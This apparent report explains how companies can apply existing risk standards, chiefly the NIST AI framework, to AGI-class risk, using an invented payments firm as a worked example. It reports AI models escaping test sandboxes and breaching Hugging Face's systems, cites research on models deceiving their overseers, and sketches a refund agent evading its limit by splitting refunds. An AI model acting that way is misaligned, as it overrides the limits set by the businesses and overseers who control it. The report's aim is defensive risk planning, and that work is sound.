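# How companies prepare for artificial general intelligence with existing risk and management standards

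## What companies are preparing for, and the standards they already have

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold and whether any system has reached it. Companies have to plan for AGI anyway, and many are using tools they already had: general risk management frameworks, two documents written for the AI of 2023, and scales for grading how well an organisation runs its processes.

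Companies routinely use these tools to decide who owns a risk, how serious it is, what to tell the board, and how an auditor can check whether anyone acted. The tools were not written for AGI, so how far they apply to it is an open question.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter has probably the best-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An economic measure suits a company, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see two problems with this definition in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper usually called "Levels of AGI". Some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price. The definition also seems to count a system only once somebody deploys it, even though law or custom may keep a capable system out of use.

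"Levels of AGI" grades systems on performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it covers. A general system earns a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The paper also outlines which risks become prominent at each level.

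| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Risks that come to the fore |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Misuse by people; tasks done wrongly |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Misuse by people; tasks done wrongly |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Job displacement and economic disruption; fewer plain errors |
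| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Systems that deceive their operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | As for level 4, plus a military or political lead for whichever country gets there first |

Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1. They think level 2 fits most earlier ideas of AGI. Level 2 is also the closest match to the definition at the top of this section. They place the AGI definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4, so two people can use "AGI" to mean systems two levels apart.

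A third approach borrows from psychology. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities taken from a standard model of human cognition, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Newer models have long overtaken both totals, but GPT-5's results still show how uneven a model's abilities can be. It earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the method leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted should pass. The method also does not measure economic effect, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, so a company could not tell from even a score of 100% which jobs the system could take over.

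### Why a company cannot wait for agreement

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that it likely marks the onset of AGI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words quoted in that title. In remarks quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He noted that the term no longer has any contractual effect. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had terms that depended on it. Siegler concludes that AGI is now a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that same month that AGI had arrived. According to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists.

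Researchers are no closer to agreement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived when machines began to have language, which was several years ago. Joscha Bach, who has worked on the idea since its early days, argues that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models use. Agreement on benchmark scores would not settle this dispute.

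AI can cause harm well before it meets any agreed definition of AGI, so the label matters less to a company than the debate over it might suggest. A criminal can use a model that excels at breaking into software even if it scores poorly on long-term memory. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety. For example, it might become strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning. "AGI-class risk" therefore means harm to a company, or through it to others, from AI at or near the level of AGI, including harm that begins before anyone agrees AGI has arrived.

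Some of that harm has already happened. Snyder (2026) recounts in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* that AI agents broke through their controls in the second half of 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with limited human approval of each step. Hugging Face's security staff had to deal with the intrusion regardless of what anyone called the model behind it.

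### How soon, and according to whom

The models of late 2026 are strong but uneven. According to OpenAI figures collected by the AGI Society, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof and that it then used Astra to formalise and check it. This disclosure is probably more important to planners than the scores, because it means that the best model customers can buy and test is not the best one that exists.

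Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They found that 91% of the staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Asked about their own jobs, more than half of the staff thought AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work by then, compared with only 5% of US workers. Some executives outside the AI industry also expect rapid progress. Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, expects AGI within 18 months, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’*.

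An outside panel gives much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition: the system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

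The experts' median forecast also gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, again on condition that it arrives this century. Multiplying that by the 80% gives about a one-in-five chance within thirteen years, though this is a rough estimate because medians do not strictly combine this way. Most boards would take a one-in-five chance of losing the head office seriously. The definition of AGI is also stricter than companies need for planning. A system that beat top professionals in all occupations but one would not meet it, nor would a system that cost six times as much as a person, yet either could upend a business.

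The surveys are also not directly comparable. Making a Nobel-level discovery is different from outperforming professionals in every office job. Anthropic's staff may know more than outsiders about what is coming, but they also have reasons to believe in their employer's product. Still, the panel's short-term forecasts give some reason to favour the faster timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the experts expected over eight months had appeared in under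 three weeks. One benchmark of software tasks cannot settle a forecast about every occupation, but a company that reviews its risks each quarter could have missed the whole increase between reviews.

### The dispute over planning

Forrester's *The CIO's Guide To AI Readiness*, written for heads of information technology, treats the arrival date of AGI as mostly irrelevant. It argues that today's models can already deliver value and that the maturity of a firm's IT sets it apart: governance, data, technical debt, and staff who understand the tools. Forrester's analysts reviewed 20 such capabilities and built four scenarios, from which they conclude that prepared organisations succeed and unprepared ones fail, whether AI advances slowly or breaks through.

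BCG, the management consultancy, is more pessimistic about AGI but gives similar practical advice. It argues that company leaders "cannot really prepare for true AGI", because such a system would make knowledge work obsolete and eliminate most competitive advantage. They should plan instead for AI that keeps improving but stays "jagged", superb at some skills and poor at others. The argument borrows from Pascal's wager. If nothing a company does will help it in one future, it should choose the action that works best in the other. BCG gives technical reasons to expect the jagged future, including the finite supply of human text and the failure of current models to learn on the job. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to reach AGI.

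Much of this depends on how AGI is defined. BCG's "true AGI" means virtuoso ability across the full breadth of human cognition, which is level 4 or 5 in the scheme of Morris and colleagues. Perhaps no strategy survives that, but companies could first spend years with AI at levels 2 and 3. BCG's own evidence includes an intermediate case. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and later reversed the order. A firm outside the United States that had built its operations on one of those models could have prepared for that quite cheaply by arranging a second supplier. The wager also concerns profit. Even if a company has no way to keep its margins in a world without knowledge work, it may still be able to stop an AI agent from emptying a customer's account.

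Forrester's claim is easier to accept but harder to test. Good data and clear governance surely help, but Forrester bases its conclusion that they decide the outcome in every future on scenarios it built around its own IT framework, and only its clients can read the full report. BCG says change management and culture will distinguish one company from another. Like Forrester, it has a stake in its conclusion, because it sells help with both. Snyder, a senior fellow at the Wharton School, gives the advice that comes closest to telling leaders to plan for several futures at once. He sets out four trajectories to 2030 because, he argues, recent signals point in very different directions.

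### Developers, deployers and exposed firms

What a company can do depends on whether it develops or deploys frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models and can delay, restrict or refuse to release them. A deployer uses another company's frontier model. It has no say over training, but it chooses the supplier, the data the model can access and the actions the model can take. The choice of actions matters a lot because it limits how autonomous the model can be. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability. In their account, a more capable model makes more autonomy possible, but the deployer can still keep it as a tool that a person controls.

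An exposed firm uses no frontier model itself but can be harmed by other people's use of one. For example, a fraudster could clone the voice of a haulage company's managing director and phone the accounts clerk to ask for a transfer, even if the company still uses paper invoices. In a 2024 poll that TechRadar's *Moving past the hype* (2025) cites, 26% of executives said that deepfakes had targeted their organisation's financial and accounting data within the past year. Developers and deployers can be harmed in this way too.

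The worked examples throughout this report use an invented company that processes payments for small shops. It runs two agents on a frontier model that it buys from a developer. One agent handles customer service and can issue refunds up to a fixed limit without approval. The other reviews code before it goes into the payment system. The company's managers review its risks every quarter. The company is a deployer, and it is also heavily exposed because payments firms are frequent targets for theft.

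### Three kinds of document

People often call all the relevant documents "standards", although they serve different purposes. A risk framework is guidance on how to find, judge and deal with risks, and a company can't pass or fail it. Staff at the example company would use one to record that a fraudster might talk the service agent into false refunds, estimate the damage and choose a response.

A management system standard specifies how an organisation must run a process. It would require the example company to assign responsibility for the agent, keep records of the risk assessment, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can check all this and issue a certificate. The certificate covers only the process, so a company could hold one even if its agent were still fairly easy to fool.

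A maturity model is a scale for rating how well established an organisation's practices are. The example company would rate low if one diligent engineer checked the refunds whenever she remembered, and higher if whoever was on shift checked them every day under a written procedure.

Five documents recur in companies' preparations:

- The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, is a voluntary risk framework for AI systems.
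- ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, is the international management system standard for AI.
- ISO 31000 is a short international guideline on managing risk of any kind, and companies cannot certify against it.
- COSO ERM, from a group of American accounting and auditing associations, is a framework for enterprise risk management, which means managing all of a company's significant risks together and in relation to its objectives.
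- CMMI, short for Capability Maturity Model Integration, is a maturity model that grew out of efforts to judge software suppliers to the US military, and many later AI maturity models borrow its ladder.

Even the newest of these dates from the months when Morris and colleagues were placing the best chatbots at level 1. There seems to be no recognised standard written for AGI itself. In a 2025 TechRadar opinion piece, an executive at the IT services firm Cognizant wrote that ISO and the engineering body IEEE were proposing early frameworks for AGI safety, but did not name any. Most of what companies can find is older material relabelled for AGI. For example, *Preparing for AGI* (2025), a white paper from the software vendor Shakudo, offers the NIST framework together with TOGAF, a method for planning corporate IT systems. Academic work such as the levels scheme helps to describe a model but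 does not cover how to run a company.

BCG reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States create a standards body with power to approve frontier models before release. Such a body would examine what developers build, so the example company would still have to work out for itself what could go wrong with its refunds and code.

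## Which risks go on the register

A risk register lists a company's identified risks, each with an owner, a rating and a planned response. Someone first has to decide what kinds of risk to look for, and a risk outside those kinds can easily be left off. Developers, researchers and governments have all published categories of AI risk that a company could borrow, but they wrote these for their own purposes, and every set has gaps that matter to an ordinary company.

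### Sorting by cause

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI risks into four areas by what drives them, in particular who, if anyone, means harm. Misuse is when a user tells an AI system to do something harmful that its developer did not intend, such as helping to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is when the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent, for example by giving an answer that it "knows" is wrong but that its overseers cannot fault. A mistake is harm the system did not realise it would cause, such as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

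The areas group risks that call for similar defences, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they overlap and do not cover everything. Vetting users helps against misuse but does little about a model that is pursuing the wrong goal. For that, Shah and colleagues suggest treating the model like an untrusted insider and restricting its access. Ordinary testing deals with most mistakes.

The paper then sets aside mistakes and structural risks. It covers only severe harms, those "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and normal safety engineering already makes mistakes on that scale very unlikely. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. Both decisions make sense for a developer, but a mistake too small to harm humanity could still bankrupt a payments firm.

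The definitions also depend on what the developer intended. Suppose the example company's service agent grants refunds the company would have refused, but does nothing its developer would object to. It is hard to say whether that is misalignment in DeepMind's sense, but the company loses the money in either case.

### Sorting by domain

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing lists of AI risks into an MIT database. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The database classifies them by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by domain. Its seven domains are divided into 24 subdomains, which range from privacy and fraud to job quality and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

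The database is useful partly because it shows how incomplete any single list is. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7% of frameworks include multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact and can include one failure setting off others. Frameworks also use terms inconsistently. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training or to freedom from government surveillance, and a company would assign those to different people.

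Slattery and colleagues recommend using the subdomains as a checklist, and a company should probably use them only for that. The database does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how one risk affects another. No one has formally tested whether two people would classify the same new risk the same way. The database attributes 42% of the classified risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, but these are percentages of entries in published lists, not of accidents. A checklist built from existing lists will also tend to miss risks that most of those lists omit. The loss of an AI supplier, for example, is not one of the 24 subdomains.

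### The categories governments use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review for policymakers, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It sorts risks into just three categories. Malicious use covers criminal activity and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

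This list is short enough for a board to read, but it is narrower than the previous year's. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. The new edition leaves these to other bodies to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. A payments company could not leave privacy off its own register. Companies that follow NIST will also come across its separate list of generative AI risks.

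Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) addresses this by assessing the evidence for each risk category separately from its severity. For catastrophic risks, the possible consequences are severe, but the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments. Companies could do the same quite easily by adding a column to the register for the kind of evidence behind each entry. Without it, whoever later rates likelihood and impact may mistake a risk with little evidence for a small one.

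### Six categories for executives

The closest thing to a list for company leaders comes from Keri Pearlson of MIT. Pearlson (2025), in *AI-Proofing The Board and The C-suite*, proposes six categories, adapted from AIUC-1, a protocol from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company:

- Data and privacy: leaks, and unauthorised access to or use of data.
- Safety: harmful outputs to users.
- Security: adversarial attacks, poisoned data and unauthorised access.
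- Reliability: hallucinations and other causes of unreliable behaviour.
- Accountability: unclear or missing oversight of AI systems.
- Society: harm to society or national security that arises from cyberattacks.

Pearlson presents the six categories as a hypothesis in a proposal for a research project, which she asks companies to fund and join. The categories work well for familiar chatbot failures. She mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline refused to honour, leading to a lawsuit. The invented policy would go under reliability, and DeepMind would call it a mistake.

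The six categories work less well for AGI-class risk, because they mostly start from an AI system that the company has chosen to adopt. Pearlson's introduction names two dangers that don't start that way. Competitors that adopt AI sooner may take a company's customers, and staff may lose skills, as junior lawyers do when software reads the documents they used to learn from. Neither danger has its own category, and neither does the withdrawal of a model or a failure that hits many companies at once. Pearlson wants the eventual framework to cover the full range of societal and commercial concerns, which the six categories do not yet do. This may be partly because they came from underwriting. An insurer needs losses it can define and price, and losing a market to a better competitor is not usually one of them.

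### What the company suffers

Knowing the cause of a risk helps a company choose a defence. It also needs to know what form the harm would take so that it can assign an owner and limit the damage. AGI-class risk can affect a company in roughly six ways, and the published schemes cover some of them better than others.

| What the company suffers | Cause, in Shah and colleagues | Subdomain, in Slattery and colleagues | Named risk, in Bengio and colleagues | Category, in Pearlson |
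|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by others using AI | Misuse | Fraud and scams; cyberattacks | Criminal activity; cyberattacks | Security, in part |
| An agent exceeding its authority | Misuse, misalignment or mistake | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of robustness | Loss of control; reliability | Reliability and accountability, in part |
| Loss of an AI supplier | None | None | None | None |
| Many firms failing together through a shared model | Structural, in part | Multi-agent risks, in part | None | None |
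| Displacement of staff or of the business | Structural | Job quality; devaluation of human effort | Labour market impacts, for staff | None |
| Harm to outsiders | Any | Most of them | Most of them | Safety; data and privacy; society |

An agent exceeding its authority shows why the register needs separate columns for cause and consequence. Suppose the example company's service agent gets round its refund limit by splitting one large refund into five small ones. A fraudster may have talked it into this, which calls for identity checks. It may have learned that customers rate it highly when they get their money quickly, which calls for a change to how the company scores the agent. Or it may have misread the order, which calls for better testing. A daily cap on refunds per customer, enforced by the payment system and not by the agent, would limit the loss in all three cases, so the company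 should choose the cap if it has time for only one control.

The risk of many firms failing together is harder to classify. If a popular model consistently overlooks one kind of security flaw, every company that uses it for code review could approve that flaw in the same month. Shah and colleagues would not count this as structural, though it looks that way, because they exclude harm that better controls on one system would have prevented, and repairing the shared model would have prevented this. It is worse than an ordinary fault because all the affected companies need help at the same time, and the contractor the example company would normally call may already be working for another.

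Displacement means different things for staff and for the business. The example company could replace half its service team and benefit, at least for a while. But its customers are small shops, and if their own AI agents could compare processors every day and switch to the cheapest, the company might lose its margin without any of its systems failing. Managers may not think to record this risk because it belongs to strategy, but it still needs an owner.

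### When the supplier disappears

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would shut off both models for every customer. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

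The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do what the researchers had shown. Its customers could not affect that dispute and had little chance of foreseeing the order. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department used a kind of letter that it does not make public.

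According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with access through the big cloud platforms to follow. Fable 5 now had a new safety filter, which Anthropic said would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. A company that used Fable 5 to review code would have needed to retest its agent before relying on it.

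The damage was probably limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies can have rebuilt their operations around it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. A withdrawal six months after release could do far more harm. The companies most at risk had probably adopted Fable 5 early, some without noticing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns about software that automatically adopts the latest model and about access hidden in sales platforms, internal tools and code-management systems.

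A second supplier might not have solved the problem either. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, so for five days most customers could not use the newest model from either company. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the two episodes, together with an unpublished "voluntary framework" for new models, amount to licensing. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) in Lawfare, the framework was still unpublished in October, and it was unclear which models it covered. Having two American suppliers protects a customer if one of them fails, but offers much less protection against a US government decision that affects both. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*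 (2026), an industry source similarly predicted that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI.

### When a test reaches someone else's systems

The other case began with safety testing. Developers measure how well their models can hack by setting them tasks in a sandbox, a test environment that should have no connection to the outside world. In the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, several of OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and reached the platform's live systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet. Meta reported a similar incident in early August. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's count had risen to four by the end of September.

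OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment, while Anthropic's could already reach the internet because of a configuration error. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. In DeepMind's terms, the Anthropic case looks like a mistake by the model on top of a mistake by people, and the OpenAI case is closer to misalignment.

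Meta and Anthropic had used the same security testing contractor, Irregular. Huo (2026) reported for NPR that Irregular had set up the leaky sandboxes for both companies. This is a small example of how a shared supplier can cause several firms to fail together. Outsourcing the work did not shift the blame away from the developers. A letter to Meta published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called "misconfigurations" with sandbox partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

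Fortune (2026) notes that all the incidents happened in internal evaluations, not in customers' deployments. Anthropic was also testing without the extra safeguards that its public models carry. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the example company's refund agent will start breaking into other businesses, but better evidence that unintended access can go unnoticed. The earliest Anthropic incident dated from April, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until extra monitoring revealed it. A deployer that assumes its agent cannot reach some system should test that assumption regularly.

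The incidents also belong on the registers of companies that had no part in the tests. Security teams usually picture an attacker with a motive, such as a thief who wants money. An AI system that gets into a company's systems during a test isn't seeking a ransom, and it may not have chosen its target for any reason the company could have anticipated. A register entry for "unauthorised access, by a person or an AI system" would cover this case, while one for "attack by criminals" would miss it.

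### One entry in full

The example company runs both its agents on one bought-in model, so losing the supplier is a good entry to start with.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | A government order, a contract dispute or the developer's own decision takes the model out of service. |
| Event | Both agents stop on the same day, with little or no notice and no date for their return. |
| Consequence | Refund requests pile up. New code waits for review, or goes live without it. Some shops leave. |
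| Owner | The head of operations, who can switch models without waiting for the quarterly review. |
| Early indicator | The share of work that depends on one model; days since the fallback last passed a test; restrictions on comparable models. |
| Response | Keep a list of everything that calls the model. Block automatic upgrades. Keep a tested fallback for each agent. If the code agent stops, release nothing until an engineer has reviewed it. |

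A hypothetical example shows how much the fallback could reduce a backlog. Suppose a company receives 600 refund requests a day, its agent settles 500 of them, and its staff can handle at most 300. Without the agent, the backlog would grow by 300 a day and reach 5,700 after nineteen days, the length of the Fable 5 shutdown. Once the agent returned, the company could settle 800 requests a day, 200 more than it receives, so clearing the backlog would take another 28 or 29 days. With a fallback that took two days to start and worked as well as the agent, the backlog would peak at 600 and clear in three more days.

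Two days is realistic only if the company has already done its checks. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to review customer commitments, data restrictions and validation procedures before they move work to another model. Even two models from one developer can have different terms. For example, Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, and a payments company might have promised its shops something stricter. The law firm also recommends recording when access ended and which model replaced the original. Given what happened in June, the company should probably choose at least one fallback that a single government could not withdraw along with the original, such as a model the company can download and run on its own servers.

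The early indicators are the weakest part of the entry. News about restrictions is worth following, but it may give no warning, since the June order was secret and took effect the same evening. The other two indicators therefore measure the company's own dependence, which it can check on any day.

The code agent's fallback also assumes that the company still has engineers who can review payment code by hand, which could stop being true without anyone noticing. If the agent does all the reviewing for two years, new engineers will not learn how, just as Pearlson's junior lawyers no longer learn from reading documents. The head of operations could guard against this by having engineers review a few changes by hand every week and comparing their findings with the agent's.

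## How the NIST framework handles a risk

Once a risk is on the register, the company has to decide who may accept it, how to tell whether it is growing, and when to switch the system off. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework divides this work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers responsibilities and policies for the whole company. In the other three, staff map a particular AI system's context and risks, measure those risks, and manage them by choosing a response.

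NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as having an inventory of AI systems, and leaves the method to the company. A company may choose the subcategories it needs, and NIST does not intend them as a checklist or a fixed sequence. But NIST expects most users to start with Map once Govern is in place, and to keep repeating the functions as the system changes.

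The example company's service agent could get around its refund limit of, say, $100 by splitting large refunds into smaller ones. In this example, the developer has released a new version of the model, and the company wants to move the agent onto it.

### Govern: who answers for the agent

Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. This matters because changing the model behind an agent is often a one-line edit to a settings file, and an engineer who makes that edit could in effect accept a new risk on the company's behalf. To follow Govern 2.3, the example company would have an executive approve the new version, or write down who may approve it and within what limits.

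Govern 1.5 covers periodic review. The company chooses how often to do this, so it can review the agent at every change of model as well as every quarter. Govern 1.7 covers the safe retirement of AI systems. If the company retires the old agent but forgets to cancel its login to the payment system, a thief who finds the login can still issue refunds.

Two subcategories deal with other companies' products. Govern 6.1 calls for policies on risks from third parties, and Govern 6.2 calls for contingency plans in case a high-risk third-party system fails. The company decides what counts as high-risk. If it rated the service agent as low-risk because each refund is small, it could follow Govern 6.2 and still have no fallback if the model became unavailable.

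### Map: what could happen, and how bad it would be

The company next writes down what the agent is for, who uses it and how people oversee it (Map 1.1 and 3.5). It also sets its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is ready to bear (Map 1.5). For example, it might accept $2,000 a month in mistaken refunds but no refund above $100 without a person's approval. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, using past experience, public incident reports and outside feedback (Map 5.1).

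The size of this impact depends more on the payment system than on the model. An agent that issues 500 refunds a day, each at the $100 limit, pays out $50,000. But an agent that splits refunds can issue more than 500, so the limit on each refund doesn't limit the daily total. The payment system could cap that total directly, for example at $60,000 a day. Likelihood is harder to estimate, because the new version has no track record and the old version's record may not apply to it.

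Map 4 extends the exercise to components the company buys, including the model. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an earlier chapter of the framework, warns that a developer may measure risk differently from its customers and may not disclose how. A developer might test thoroughly whether a new model helps with hacking or biological weapons but never check whether it splits refunds, so the example company has to run that test itself.

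### Measure: what the company can test, and what it can't

Measure 2.3 calls for tests under conditions similar to those of real use. Suppose testers try in 300 conversations to talk the new version into splitting a refund, and they fail every time. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. If fraudsters made 20 equally skilful attempts a day, the company could still lose money to about one every five days, or six a month.

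That calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble the fraudsters' and that the agent behaves the same way in both settings. The company can't fully check either assumption. A more capable model may also find a way round the limit that no tester thought of. Under Measure 1.1, the company documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure, and under Measure 3.2 it considers ways to track risks that have no good metric yet. The example company could count how often one customer receives several refunds just under $100, which would show some kinds of splitting whatever their cause.

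NIST's *Framing Risk* says that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. This is probably the framework's most useful point for AGI-class risk.

Measure 2.6 calls for the company to demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe, that its remaining risk is within tolerance and that it can fail safely. A company that has recorded a risk as unmeasurable can't demonstrate that the risk is within tolerance, and NIST gives no rule for which subcategory should prevail. One option is to limit what the agent can do. Even if the company can't measure the chance that the agent will find a new trick, it can test whether the payment system stops at $60,000, and then ask whether it could bear a loss of that size.

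### Manage: choosing a response, and switching the agent off

In Manage 1.1, the company decides whether to go ahead. Manage 1.3 lists four responses to each high-priority risk. The example company could mitigate the risk with a cap, transfer part of it to an insurer, avoid it by taking away the agent's power to issue refunds, or accept it. Manage 1.4 calls for a record of whatever risk remains for users, in this case the shops that pay for mistaken refunds.

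NIST's Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, with clearly assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose behaviour does not fit its intended use. For the service agent, these could be three separate steps, with staff taking over its cases, blocking its refunds while it keeps answering questions, or shutting it down completely.

Suppose at two in the morning the monitoring shows forty refunds of $99 to one account. The supervisor on duty needs permission to stop the agent and a way to do so that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, such as cancelling its login at the payment system. She also needs to know that nobody will blame her for the backlog while the agent is off. An executive should decide in advance how much backlog is acceptable, and someone should practise the shutdown, although Manage 2.4 does not explicitly require practice.

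Manage 2.4 applies only after a problem with a system has appeared. It gives the company no reason to act on a new version that is much better at finding loopholes but has not yet used one. Manage 2.3 covers recovery from a previously unknown risk, but also only after somebody has identified it.

### Risk tolerance and the instruction to stop

NIST states in *Framing Risk* that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says companies should follow their sector's existing rules or, if there are none, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. This is sensible for refunds, since a bank and a flower shop can afford different losses. But NIST also says that a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance. Severe risks from highly capable AI seem to be such a case.

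NIST does, however, give an instruction for AI systems that present unacceptable risk: "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the company can sufficiently manage the risk. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

The third example is the most relevant to AGI and also the vaguest. NIST does not define "catastrophic" or say how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as "present". Companies might have to stop using most frontier models if any credible chance is enough, but the example adds little to the other two if the danger must first be evident.

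NIST treats risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad the consequences would be, but two boards could combine the same figures differently and both say they had followed NIST. Suppose the example company's code agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of approving a flaw that lets a thief take $200 million. The expected loss is only $20,000 a year, so a board that ranks risks by expected loss would keep the agent. A board that asks whether the company could survive the theft might switch the agent off.

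The instruction is also easy to miss because it appears in the framework's discussion of how to prioritise risks, and none of the 72 subcategories repeats it. It is of little use to a company that only buys AI. The example company can stop using a model, but it can't make the developer stop training the next one. The instruction doesn't help an exposed firm either, because the firm has no AI activity of its own to stop.

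The instruction can still help a risk manager who wants to pause a profitable system, because it comes from a US government document that treats stopping as a normal outcome of risk management. But NIST doesn't specify what to observe, at what level to act, who should act, or what would justify a restart, so the company has to decide these itself. For example, the head of operations might suspend the code agent if it approves a planted flaw that moves money without a second signature, and restore it only after it has caught every such flaw in a new set of tests.

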